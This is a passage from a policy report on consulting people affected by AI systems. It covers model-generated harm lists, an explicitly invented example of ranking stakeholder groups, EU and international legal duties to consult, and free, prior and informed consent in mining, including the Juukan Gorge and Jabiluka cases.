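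AFRIA did worse when the researchers asked which human rights each harm affected. In a sample of 168 cells, again leaving out faulty stories, only 58.2% of the answers were meaningful. In one, the model named the hiring manager's right to non-discrimination, although the applicants were the ones at risk. The model also rated severity and likelihood as high for almost every harm, so an assessor could use such a tool to add to a list but not to rank it.

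In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) published the conversation in which GPT-4 drew up their list of stakeholders, so readers can see what it left out. They asked who had a stake in a system that screens a company's job candidates and has replaced its HR manager. GPT-4 named thirteen stakeholders, including regulators, rival employers, applicants' families and trade unions. It left out the replaced HR manager and anyone whose data the system had learned from.

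The researchers then cut the thirteen to four: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. The groups they dropped for "clarity and survey feasibility" included families, existing staff, unions and society at large. They also excluded wide social harms because such harms are hard to trace to a particular design decision. Next, 251 students, mostly in technical subjects, attended an hour's lecture and read short stories about biased systems in hiring and medicine. Each student judged two stories and chose up to two harms from a fixed list, and GPT-4 answered the same questions. For applicants, a lost opportunity was the most common choice in four of the five hiring stories. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that these are lay people's perceptions, not first-hand accounts from the people in each role.

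All three teams checked whether the items on their lists made sense. None compared the lists with what affected people report, so their percentages don't measure how many harms or people the lists missed. Current models are far better than the ones in these tests and would probably produce less nonsense. But the researchers cut thirteen stakeholders to four for practical reasons that any company would also have, and a better model would not have prevented that. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), in which simulated stakeholders discussed risks, warns that they may miss harms rooted in marginalised perspectives and that their output should only be a starting point for people's own thinking.

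### Ranking six uses: an illustration

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has listed six likely uses of its model and can consult only four groups before release. The assessor scores each use from 1 to 5 for scale, scope, remediability and likelihood. A 5 is the worst score, so a 5 for remediability means that nobody can put the harm right. She adds up the four scores for each use, then repeats the sum with scope counted twice.

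| Use | Group at risk | Scale | Scope | Remediability | Likelihood | Total | Total with scope doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about symptoms | Patients | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| Imitating voices for fraud | Fraud victims | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| Sorting job applications | Applicants | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Translating asylum interviews | Asylum seekers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
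| Tutoring in mathematics | Pupils | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 18 |
| Writing advertisements | Copywriters | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 15 |

If all criteria count equally, the developer consults patients, fraud victims, applicants and asylum seekers. If scope counts double, pupils replace asylum seekers, even though a mistranslated interview could send someone back to a country where they face torture. Giving double weight to scale or remediability keeps the original four groups, while giving it to likelihood leaves asylum seekers and pupils tied for the last place on the list.

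The definition of scope matters as much as its weight. The Council of Europe asks teams to consider the proportion of a group that a system harms, as well as the number of people. If a country's asylum service used the model in most of its interviews, the scope for asylum seekers might be 4 when scored by proportion, instead of 1. With the other scores unchanged, their total would be 17, the highest in the table.

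Small disagreements about scores can also change the list. If a teacher persuaded the assessor that bad tutoring deserved a 3 for scale, pupils would tie with applicants and asylum seekers, and three groups would be competing for two places. The assessor guessed these scores before talking to any of the groups, so she should treat groups one point apart as tied. A few early conversations with each group would help her check the scores. She could also reserve a place for any group with a 5 for scale, however small the group, which would fit the Council of Europe's suggestion that a scoring method account for grave harms that reach few people.

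The result is still a list of groups. But now that the assessor has a use in mind, she can choose a country and use the older methods again. She might begin with an interpreter and a legal aid lawyer, ask them to introduce her to people who have been through the interview, and ask those people who else she should meet.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployers

A company that updates its products every few weeks cannot repeat this exercise each time. BSR suggests three layers of consultation. Across the organisation, a standing group of outside advisers comments on a wide range of questions. For a particular issue, such as a new policy or type of product, the company holds a one-off consultation with people who know the subject, as the chat platform Discord did with ECNL. For individual products, it includes questions about harm in its existing user research and testing, and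 recruits a specially chosen group when the risk is high.

In the illustration, the standing advisers might be the first to hear that asylum services have started using the model. The developer could hold a one-off consultation on voice imitation and recruit patients to discuss answers about symptoms. The layers make consultation affordable, but they do not reach everyone equally. User research includes only users, so a rejected applicant will be consulted at the product level only if someone has already classed the product as high-risk.

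BSR also divides the work along the chain from supplier to deployer. Suppliers consult data labellers about their working conditions. Model developers consult people about how to build and release the model and what access to give other companies. Firms that build products on the model consult before settling a product's direction or entering a new market, and deployers consult before buying a risky product or using it in a new setting. In hiring, for example, the employer would talk to applicants, the software firm would talk to people with unusual CVs, and the developer would ask whether its model should rank people at all.

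This division works when each use has a deployer that knows it is one. In voice fraud, the only deployer is the fraudster, so probably no company will look for the victims unless the developer does. Some ordinary uses have the same problem. A recruiter may paste a pile of CVs into a general chatbot without telling anyone. No software firm is involved, the employer does not know it has become a deployer, and the developer sees one conversation among millions.

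Assessors can also miss harm that builds up across many deployers. If a model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, each employer that uses it turns away a few of them and might find nothing alarming if it consults its own applicants. But an applicant rejected by thirty employers has a much more serious problem. The Council of Europe tells assessors to consider the combined effect of similar systems, but an employer seldom knows which others use the same model. The developer may know which companies build on its model, and can ask them which employers they supply.

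## What do laws and international standards require, and of whom?

BSR's division of consultation between developers and deployers is only advice, and the UN Guiding Principles do not legally bind companies. The binding rules that bear on AI are mostly European, and they differ in whom they oblige and how firmly they call for consultation. In an EU law, the articles create duties. Courts use the recitals, which make up the preamble, to interpret those articles, but a company that ignores a call to consult in a recital has not broken the law.

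### The AI Act's duties for deployers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including uses in recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services. Under Article 27, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses a high-risk tool to sort job applications would therefore have to do a FRIA, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

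The council would describe how and how often it will use the tool, the categories of people likely to be affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for such systems. But Article 27 does not require the council to speak to anyone affected. Its staff could list "applicants with gaps in their employment" as a category, guess at the risks without asking any of those applicants, and still comply fully.

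The EU AI Act mentions consultation on impact assessments only in Recital 96, which is part of its preamble. The recital says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". It uses "should" for the assessment itself, so "could" looks deliberate.

The European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which appears in a legal opinion by the data rights agency AWO (2023), contained two requirements that Article 27 lacks. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies would have had to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have been required not to use the system and to tell its provider. Even this draft relied on proxies for affected people, naming equality bodies, consumer agencies, data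 protection agencies, unions and employers' associations.

Some organisations still hope to restore consultation through practice. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement "essential in performing FRIAs". *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) makes deliberation with affected groups a condition of a meaningful FRIA. Their best opportunity may be the questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must write for deployers. If it included questions about whom the deployer had consulted and what they said, a deployer that had consulted nobody would have to tell the regulator so.

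FRIAs will not be compulsory until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the start date for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. It also lets deployers copy relevant parts of their data protection assessments into the FRIA. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that some companies had wanted to abolish FRIAs. ECNL also expects providers to rush systems to market before the new date, because systems already on sale by then are exempt until someone substantially modifies them. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

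### The AI Act's duties for developers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable, large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so a developer may have to consider discrimination when its model is used in hiring, but it has no duty to consult anyone about it.

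The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code lists interviews and community consultations as possible sources of information, alongside web searches and literature reviews, so a developer could follow it without consulting any affected people. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect".

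### Data protection and platform law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, can cover a developer while it is still designing a model. Under Article 35, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must assess the effects before using it if the use is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". The organisation may take commercial interests and security into account.

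The GDPR does not define "where appropriate", but AWO slightly overstates the problem when it argues that the phrase strips the requirement to consult of any enforceable meaning. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 ask an organisation that decides against consulting to record its reasons, so a regulator can at least demand to see them. The public can seldom see them, because organisations rarely publish these assessments.

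The GDPR also covers only people whose data an organisation uses. For a developer training a model, these may include people who posted online and users whose conversations it keeps. A job applicant's CV is usually the employer's responsibility rather than the developer's. A household near a data centre has no claim under Article 35(9) if its only complaint is about water. The Commission has proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which could leave even fewer people covered. ECNL reported in May 2026 that the proposal was still under negotiation.

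Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires providers of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights. They must do this every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to Recital 90, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, they should "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted" and, "where appropriate", involve representatives of those groups, for example through surveys, focus groups or round tables. This is much stronger than Recital 96 of the AI Act, but recitals are not legally binding.

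The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in this category, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

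It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, since many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" under Article 34. Even if it does not, they think the Commission can examine how the model's training data and design affect the information people receive. The Commission will have to settle the assessment's scope as it supervises OpenAI.

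Even on the broadest reading, the duty applies to ChatGPT as a service. It would not extend to a hiring tool that another firm built on the same model, and a developer that only sells its model to other businesses would have no such duty. The DSA assessment has become more important for the services it does cover, because under the omnibus it is the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine.

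### The due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to an outright duty to consult. It requires companies to consult stakeholders at set stages, including when they gather information about their harmful impacts. EU legislators weakened the directive in early 2026 through an omnibus law. *Breakdown* (2025), which compares the old and new texts, reports that the number of compulsory stages fell from five to three. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* adds that the definition of stakeholders no longer includes consumers, human rights institutions or civil society organisations. It still includes employees, trade unions and affected communities. A chatbot's users would now have to qualify as affected individuals instead of as consumers.

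The directive also covers far fewer companies than before. Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* gives the new thresholds for EU companies as 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. A European developer with a few hundred staff is therefore exempt, however many people its model affects. A company based outside the EU is covered if it has €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Covered companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*.

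The directive covers an AI developer's own operations, its subsidiaries and its supply chain, including data labellers. On the customer side, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store the developer's products. It therefore probably does not cover applicants rejected by a customer's hiring tool, unless a court decided that a fault in the model counted as harm from the developer's own operations.

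The Commission is preparing guidelines on the directive. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) Guidelines*, a response from August 2026, asks for companies to consult affected people both to identify harms and to decide which to tackle first. It warns that people may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, and suggests that where speaking up is dangerous, companies first ask unions and rights groups how to approach people safely. The Centre also worries that companies will rely mainly on digital "worker voice" tools for engagement. For labellers who could lose their contracts, asking unions and rights groups first would be more useful than another online survey.

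### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, not companies. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Article 16 requires states to adopt measures for assessing the risks of AI. These measures must take account of stakeholders' perspectives "where appropriate", in particular those of people whose rights may be affected.

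The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. A state may apply the convention's obligations to other private companies or address the risks in some other way, so whether a developer has to consult anyone depends on national law. HUDERIA, the assessment method with the early triage step, is one way to put Article 16 into practice, but no state has to use it.

### The OECD guidance

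The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, covers more of the AI value chain than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. It is meant for companies that supply data, labour, finance or computing power, companies that design and run AI systems, and companies that use them. Developers of general-purpose AI belong to the second group.

The OECD guidance has six steps: the four in the UN's due diligence cycle, plus building responsible conduct into company policies and helping to provide a remedy. The OECD treats stakeholder engagement as part of every step. It suggests that companies involve stakeholders when they discuss what a product is for, design it, select the data, and train and test it, and again after release. Developers make many of their most important choices in the earlier stages.

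The OECD defines relevant stakeholders as those whom AI could harm and their representatives. Its examples include people whose private data or intellectual property was used to train a model, data workers, communities affected by computing facilities, employees monitored by AI, and people affected by government services that use AI. A company should prioritize those most likely to be affected and make special efforts to reach the most vulnerable.

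The OECD concedes that a very large company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to engage people at several stages for each one. The company may instead consult at a higher level and apply the lessons to individual products. Engagement on a specific product "may only be practical for certain high-risk contexts".

This is sensible for a bank with three hundred small tools, but less so for a general-purpose developer, which may have only a few main models, each with hundreds of uses. Such a developer could practically consult people about its next model, though not about every use. Deciding which contexts are high-risk before consulting anyone is also circular, as in HUDERIA's triage.

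The OECD accepts that trade secrets, intellectual property and competition law are legitimate barriers to some disclosure and engagement, but it still expects companies to try in good faith to communicate and engage. For example, a developer might reasonably refuse to show job applicants its training code, but it could still tell them that its next model will be better at ranking people and ask them what could go wrong. The OECD does not specify who should judge whether a claim of secrecy is genuine, so in practice the company decides.

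Anyone who thinks a company has not followed the underlying OECD guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation and must publish a final statement. The office can recommend changes but cannot fine the company.

### The critics' objections

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that campaigned for stronger text, calls the guidance disappointing but useful. It welcomes the emphasis on engaging affected people at every step, but mainly objects that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms from AI, with examples. The OECD says it chose a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would not go out of date. That is a fair reason not to publish a fixed list, but the guidance could still give more examples, which help a company notice whom it has forgotten. OECD Watch also wanted the guidance to say explicitly that other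 AI standards are weak on engagement and remedy. The OECD says that existing frameworks cover both subjects "less comprehensively", but doesn't name the frameworks or urge anyone to change them.

The Manushya Foundation, which works with activists and communities in Southeast Asia, goes much further. In *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco (2026) rejects the language of risk because, she argues, it turns violations into probabilities for companies to manage. The OECD's wording partly supports her objection, since it defines risks as "actual and potential adverse impacts", which makes an injury that has already happened a "risk". But the OECD also expects companies to stop harm and help to remedy it, which goes beyond managing probabilities.

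Her criticism about labour is partly mistaken. She objects to "the lack of any mention of data labellers in countries like the Philippines". The guidance names no such countries, but it lists data annotation among the activities it covers, acknowledges harmful labour practices in the industry, and counts data workers as stakeholders. She is right that it excludes the mining of raw materials for chips, for which the OECD refers companies to its separate guidance on minerals. That guidance covers cobalt miners, but a developer could assess its model under the AI guidance without considering them.

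Linis-Dinco's strongest objection is that voluntary rules will not protect anyone, and she calls for binding global laws. The OECD accepts that its recommendations are separate from legal liability. It points out that legislators are increasingly writing due diligence expectations into law, but the weakening of the EU directive shows that they can also remove them.

### The gap between duties and design choices

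| Instrument | Who must assess | Is consultation required? | Does it reach the model's developer? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | No, a recital suggests it | Only if it is also such a deployer | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | No, the Code lists it as an option | Yes | August 2025 |
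| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | "Where appropriate", with the people whose data it is | Yes, for its own use of data | May 2018 |
| DSA, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | No, a recital recommends it | Only through a service such as ChatGPT | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| Due diligence directive | Very large companies | Yes, at three stages | Yes, if it is large enough, but mainly for its operations and suppliers | July 2029 |
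| Council of Europe convention | Depends on national law | States must consider affected people's views "where appropriate" | Depends on national law | Entry into force, for states that ratify |
| OECD guidance | All companies in the AI value chain | Recommended at every step | Yes | February 2026, voluntary |

EU legislators mostly assign duties towards people affected by a particular use of AI to the organisation closest to that use, such as a council, a bank or a chatbot service. But the model's developer chooses the training data, the languages to test and the requests the model refuses, and those choices shape every later use. The laws that could require a developer to consult people mainly concern its workers, its suppliers and people whose data it uses. None clearly requires it to consult the people affected by its customers' use of the model.

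AWO offers the best defence of this arrangement. The same text generator could be used to write a wedding speech or to talk to a person in a mental health crisis, and only the deployer knows which it will be. AWO argues that making developers predict every effect of every use would be "completely unrealistic" and would undermine the rest of their risk management. The deployer also controls the procedure around the tool, so job applicants who want a human to review every rejection, for example, need to tell the employer.

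This is a good argument against making developers assess everything, but it does not show that they should consult nobody. In 2023, AWO itself foresaw that people would use chatbots in mental health crises, and a developer could have done the same and spoken to people who had been through one. The omnibus also shows that legislators are willing to hold companies responsible for foreseeable uses. It bans providers from selling AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. A provider that can foresee this misuse well enough to prevent it can also consult people who have suffered it.

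The defence would also be stronger if developers received what deployers learned. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm that builds a high-risk system must agree in writing with its model supplier on the information and technical access it needs. This moves information from the developer towards the deployer. In the other direction, deployers must report risks and serious incidents to the provider of the high-risk system, but that provider may be a software firm rather than the model's developer. A council that consulted applicants as part of its FRIA would send the results to a national authority, while the AI Office supervises the model. No rule requires anyone to pass the applicants' views on to the developer. The Parliament's 2023 draft would at least have required a deployer that could not mitigate the risks to tell the provider.

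The gap is therefore justified for decisions about a particular use, but it is hard to justify for decisions that only the developer can make. A narrower duty would avoid AWO's objection. It could require a developer, before a major release, to consult people about a short list of its own choices, such as whether the model should rank job applicants or copy a stranger's voice, and then publish what it changed. The list would also have to cover foreseeable misuse, such as voice fraud. Deployers would still consult people about their own uses and would report relevant findings to the developer.

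## How does consent-based consultation work in mining and oil, and what is its record?

Under most of the laws and standards described so far, a company can consult people properly and still do what they asked it not to do. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is supposed to let Indigenous peoples refuse a mine, an oil well or a plantation on their land. Mining companies resisted FPIC for decades and now largely accept it formally. How well they practise it matters for anyone who wants to apply it to AI.

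### What the four words require

Each word adds a condition, as IHRB's *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)?* (2022) explains. (IHRB is the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank.)

- **Free:** nobody coerces, intimidates or manipulates the community, which runs the process itself and to its own timetable. A deadline set by the company's investors would breach this.
- **Prior:** the request comes well before anyone authorises the project or starts work. A government that licenses a mine and then asks has asked too late, even if nobody has dug a hole.
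- **Informed:** people get accurate and complete information in a language and form they can use, and keep getting it. A thousand-page technical report in English would not do for a community that passes on its knowledge by word of mouth.
- **Consent:** the community decides collectively, through its own customary procedures, and may say yes, no, or yes with conditions.

The right to give or withhold free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) belongs to the community as a whole. A company that persuades forty families to sign separate contracts has therefore not obtained FPIC, unless the community's own rules treat those signatures as a collective decision.

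The right to consent is collective because it rests on self-determination. Under Article 1 of both main United Nations human rights covenants, all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their own development. If a people governs itself, deciding what happens to its territory is part of governing. This claim is stronger than the claim to be heard, which any affected person has. A company still needs the community's consent even if it learns everything the community knows or designs a mine that would make the community richer.

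### The legal sources, and what other communities are owed

The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 (1989) requires states that have ratified it to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) covers more states but is not a treaty. Under Article 19, states are to consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 applies the same wording to projects that affect their lands or resources.

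Also in 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Saramaka v. Suriname*, a case about logging and mining on the Saramaka people's territory. The court held that major projects that would profoundly affect a large part of that territory required the Saramakas' consent "in accordance with their traditions and customs". The Saramakas descend from Africans who escaped slavery, so the court was protecting a tribal people not indigenous to the region.

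All three sources are addressed to states, and IHRB reports that companies have often avoided formal FPIC unless national law required it. Lenders can impose conditions on companies more directly. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to businesses, has required FPIC for certain kinds of project since 2012, under its Performance Standard 7. If an IFC-financed mine would relocate an Indigenous community that has not consented, the project should stop, even if the government has approved it.

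That example comes from the OECD's (2016) guidance on stakeholder engagement for mining, oil and gas companies. At the time, the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies did not mention FPIC. According to OECD Watch's *Indigenous Peoples’ Rights*, the OECD now expects companies to respect FPIC under those guidelines.

Non-Indigenous farmers downstream of the same mine have no right to refuse it under these instruments. The company owes them meaningful engagement, which under the extractive guidance must continue for the life of the mine. The OECD also calls for "some sharing of decision-making power", but this falls well short of a right to refuse. Some voluntary standards extend FPIC to other communities that depend on the land.

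### From the first visit to the last inspection

Suppose a company wants to dig a copper mine where an Indigenous people herds reindeer. Most of the steps in this example come from the OECD guidance.

A company planning a mine on herders' land starts by finding out who uses the land and how they govern themselves. The affected area may be much bigger than the pit, because noise and roads can change where the animals migrate. The herders may hold the land by custom, without a title the state recognises. The company also needs to know who can speak for them, whether a council of elders or an assembly, and what earlier governments and companies did to them. It should ask the herders as well as outside experts.

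Before discussing a proposed mine, the company and the affected community agree on how the consultation will work. They list the activities that need consent, such as test drilling, building the access road and digging the pit. They also decide what will count as consent, for example a majority vote or the elders' approval, and what will happen if the answer is no. Some peoples write these rules down before any company arrives, in documents called community protocols.

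The herders will need lawyers and technical advisers, whom they usually cannot afford. The company should help pay for them and agree with the herders on what support they need. This is awkward because the company would be paying advisers who must be loyal to the herders. But without this help, the herders would have to rely on the company's own experts to tell them whether the tailings dam was safe.

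The next step is to study the mine's environmental, social and cultural impacts. The herders help carry out the study because they know things that a consultant visiting in August may not, such as where the calves are born. The study should also compare different ways of building the mine, so that the herders can do more than accept or reject the company's preferred version.

The herders then decide under their own rules. They might allow test drilling and decide about the pit later. If they refuse, the OECD advises the company to ask why and whether it can meet their concerns. The company may have trouble doing this without wearing them down. If the company has concluded that the activity requires consent, and the agreed process has not produced it, the activity should not go ahead.

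If the herders agree, both sides record what the herders have consented to, what they have withheld consent for, the conditions, and anything still under negotiation. The herders take part in monitoring afterwards. The OECD rates outside verification as good when everyone involved accepts the verifier as objective, and only moderate when the company has hired a consultant. There must also be a way to complain, and the company must ask for consent again if the plans change.

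### Accepted on paper

The industry took a long time to accept even the principle of consent, as MacInnes, Colchester and Whitmore (2017) describe in *Free, prior and informed consent*. In the early 2000s, a review commissioned by the World Bank recommended that Indigenous peoples be able to give or withhold consent. In 2005 the Bank instead adopted free, prior and informed *consultation* leading to "broad community support". The International Finance Corporation (IFC) had a similar test, but replaced it with free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) after a review found the test almost useless for establishing whether people supported a project.

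The International Council on Mining and Metals, whose members include many of the largest mining companies, also moved towards consent. In its 2008 position statement, it urged early consultation but did not acknowledge a right to refuse. In its 2013 statement, it referred to companies working towards consent. Oil and gas companies were slower, and in 2017 their industry body still recommended consultation.

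MacInnes and colleagues also describe members of the council that fell far short. In Guatemala, a subsidiary of Goldcorp met Mayan communities in 2003 about its planned Marlin mine and later claimed to have consulted them, but the meetings had served to make buying land easier. All three authors work for the Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for Indigenous land rights. They were looking for failures, so their cases show how consultation goes wrong but not how often it does.

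The broadest review, *Voluntary standards and FPIC* (Wilson, 2020), analysed 84 papers on how sustainability standards apply free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) in mining, forestry, palm oil and other industries. It concluded that FPIC had become an accepted norm in industry, but found much less evidence that anyone had applied it successfully. It also found very little evidence that voluntary standards protected Indigenous rights where governments did not recognise them. ISEAL, the membership body for such standards, published the review and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the standards' failings.

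The evidence is limited as well as discouraging. Most of the papers compared the texts of standards and guidance, and few researchers had visited sites to see what happened in practice, especially at mines. Good processes may have gone unrecorded because the sites are often remote and some standards had adopted FPIC only recently. But the auditors who should have recorded them often lacked the time or skills to assess a social process, and some had conflicts of interest.

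### Juukan Gorge, 2020

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blasted two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia while extending an iron ore mine. One held evidence of human occupation going back about 46,000 years. The land's traditional owners are the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples, who believe the spirits of their dead rest in the gorge. Rio Tinto knew what was there because it had paid for archaeological work that recovered some 7,000 artefacts, including part of a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair that linked the site to the PKKP's ancestors.

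Rio Tinto had considered four plans for the mine and chose the only one that required destroying the shelters, because it gave access to the most ore. The Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia found no evidence that the company ever showed the PKKP all four plans (*Never Again*, 2020). Rio Tinto led them to believe that it could not avoid the shelters, which it later admitted was untrue.

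All of this was legal. In 2013 the state's minister had given permission under Section 18 of the Aboriginal Heritage Act, which allows a company to damage or destroy a heritage site. Officials did not ask the PKKP for their views on the application. When more evidence of the shelters' importance emerged, the law provided no way to reopen the decision. The PKKP had also signed agreements with Rio Tinto that stopped them from criticising its operations, or from using heritage laws without the company's permission. The inquiry listed the PKKP's own lawyers among those who had let them down.

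Wilson reports that some experts want standards bodies and investors to treat a negotiated agreement as a sign that a company has obtained FPIC, provided the agreement meets strict criteria. Juukan Gorge shows why those criteria matter. Rio Tinto had agreements with the PKKP that helped to silence them, so an investor who checked only for a signed document would have been wrongly reassured.

Wilson calls Rio Tinto a leading promoter of Indigenous rights and voluntary standards. But its heritage staff were on the margins of the organisation and had no clear way to take an urgent concern to the executives in London, so the company's good policy was little use to them.

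After the destruction at Juukan Gorge, three senior Rio Tinto executives and two board members, including the chief executive and the chairman, stood aside, and the company halted work around the gorge, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Juukan Gorge inquiry calls for overhaul*. The inquiry's final report in October 2021 called for traditional owners to have a right to withhold consent. According to parliament's announcement of *A Way Forward*, the inquiry also concluded that the destruction was an extreme example of something still happening elsewhere in Australia.

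The law changed more slowly. The federal government accepted seven of the report's eight recommendations, according to the *Government Response to the Inquiry into the Destruction of Juukan Gorge* from Australia's environment department (DCCEEW). On the fifth anniversary of the blast, in 2025, the Minerals Council of Australia, which represents mining companies, was still waiting for the government to deliver new national legislation.

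### Jabiluka, 2005 to 2026

The other case is Jabiluka, a large uranium deposit surrounded by Kakadu National Park in the Northern Territory. It also involves Rio Tinto, the majority owner of Energy Resources of Australia (ERA). The territory's government granted a 42-year mining lease in 1982, and ERA bought the project in 1991. ERA began digging a tunnel to the ore, but filled it in again in 2003 and promised not to mine without Aboriginal consent, as ABC News' *Traditional owners given veto over Jabiluka mine* (2005) reported.

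On 25 February 2005 the promise became a contract between ERA, the Mirarr traditional owners and the Northern Land Council, a statutory body that represents Aboriginal landowners. The contract allowed mining only with the Mirarr's written consent. ERA said it still hoped to develop the deposit one day, but it has not mined it.

The agreement came under strain in 2024, when ERA applied to renew its expiring lease for ten years. ERA said it had no plans to mine and that renewal was the best way to preserve the Mirarr's veto, according to World Nuclear News' *No extension to Jabiluka mineral lease*. But the Mirarr's own corporation opposed renewal. ERA also had a financial interest in the lease, because another company, Boss Energy, had offered A$550 million for the site, as *ERA scores win in battle to keep Jabikula uranium lease* reports.

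This time ministers heard from the Mirarr before the decision. The Mirarr and their corporation wrote to ministers repeatedly and met the federal resources minister in March 2024, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2024). On 26 July the territory's mining minister refused the renewal on federal advice. ERA challenged the refusal in court, and the court suspended it while considering the challenge. The case file in the Federal Court of Australia's *Energy Resources of Australia v Minister for Resources* (2025) listed no final ruling by August 2025.

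The need for consent has also become an issue in valuing a mining company's shares. In June 2026, a judge let a Rio Tinto subsidiary buy out ERA's last minority shareholders at 0.2 cents a share (*North Limited v Zentree Investments Limited*; Markovic, 2026). To assess whether that price was fair, the judge had to consider the lack of any present right to mine Jabiluka and the role of the traditional owners' consent.

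The Mirarr obtained their veto 23 years after the government granted the lease, so Jabiluka is not a textbook case of FPIC. A mine beside a famous national park also attracts opponents that an iron ore mine in the Pilbara does not. Still, corporate values do not easily explain the contrast with Juukan Gorge, because Rio Tinto had a controlling interest in both projects. The Mirarr had a written power to refuse mining on land owned by an Aboriginal trust, while the PKKP had agreements that took away their power to object.

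### Where the process breaks down

Companies often ask for consent too late, usually because the state has already granted permits without it. In Guyana, mining concessions and exploration permits cover two-thirds of the country, including Indigenous peoples' ancestral lands, and MacInnes and colleagues report that the government issued them without consent. By the time a company with such a permit visits a village, it has paid for the permit and told its investors. The villagers are then negotiating over how the mine will operate, when they should have been asked whether they wanted one. A careful company can still stop at this point, but it would lose the money it has spent.

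Communities can also face financial pressure to sign. The Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia found that mining companies in the Pilbara, the region that includes Juukan Gorge, in effect offered agreements on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Traditional owners who refused went without the royalties, training and jobs that came with signing. One traditional owner told the inquiry that her people "utilise our Mining Royalties to protect our Heritage from Mining Companies".

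A people can accept payment and still consent freely, since it may reasonably want a share of what comes out of its land. But consent is harder to call free when a poor community can get schools or jobs only by saying yes. Jabiluka's earlier agreements partly addressed this problem by making some payments independent of mining. ERA had to pay the Northern Land Council even while the project was suspended, according to the company's chief executive, Welsh (2024), in *Affidavit of B Welsh affirmed 7 August 2024*.

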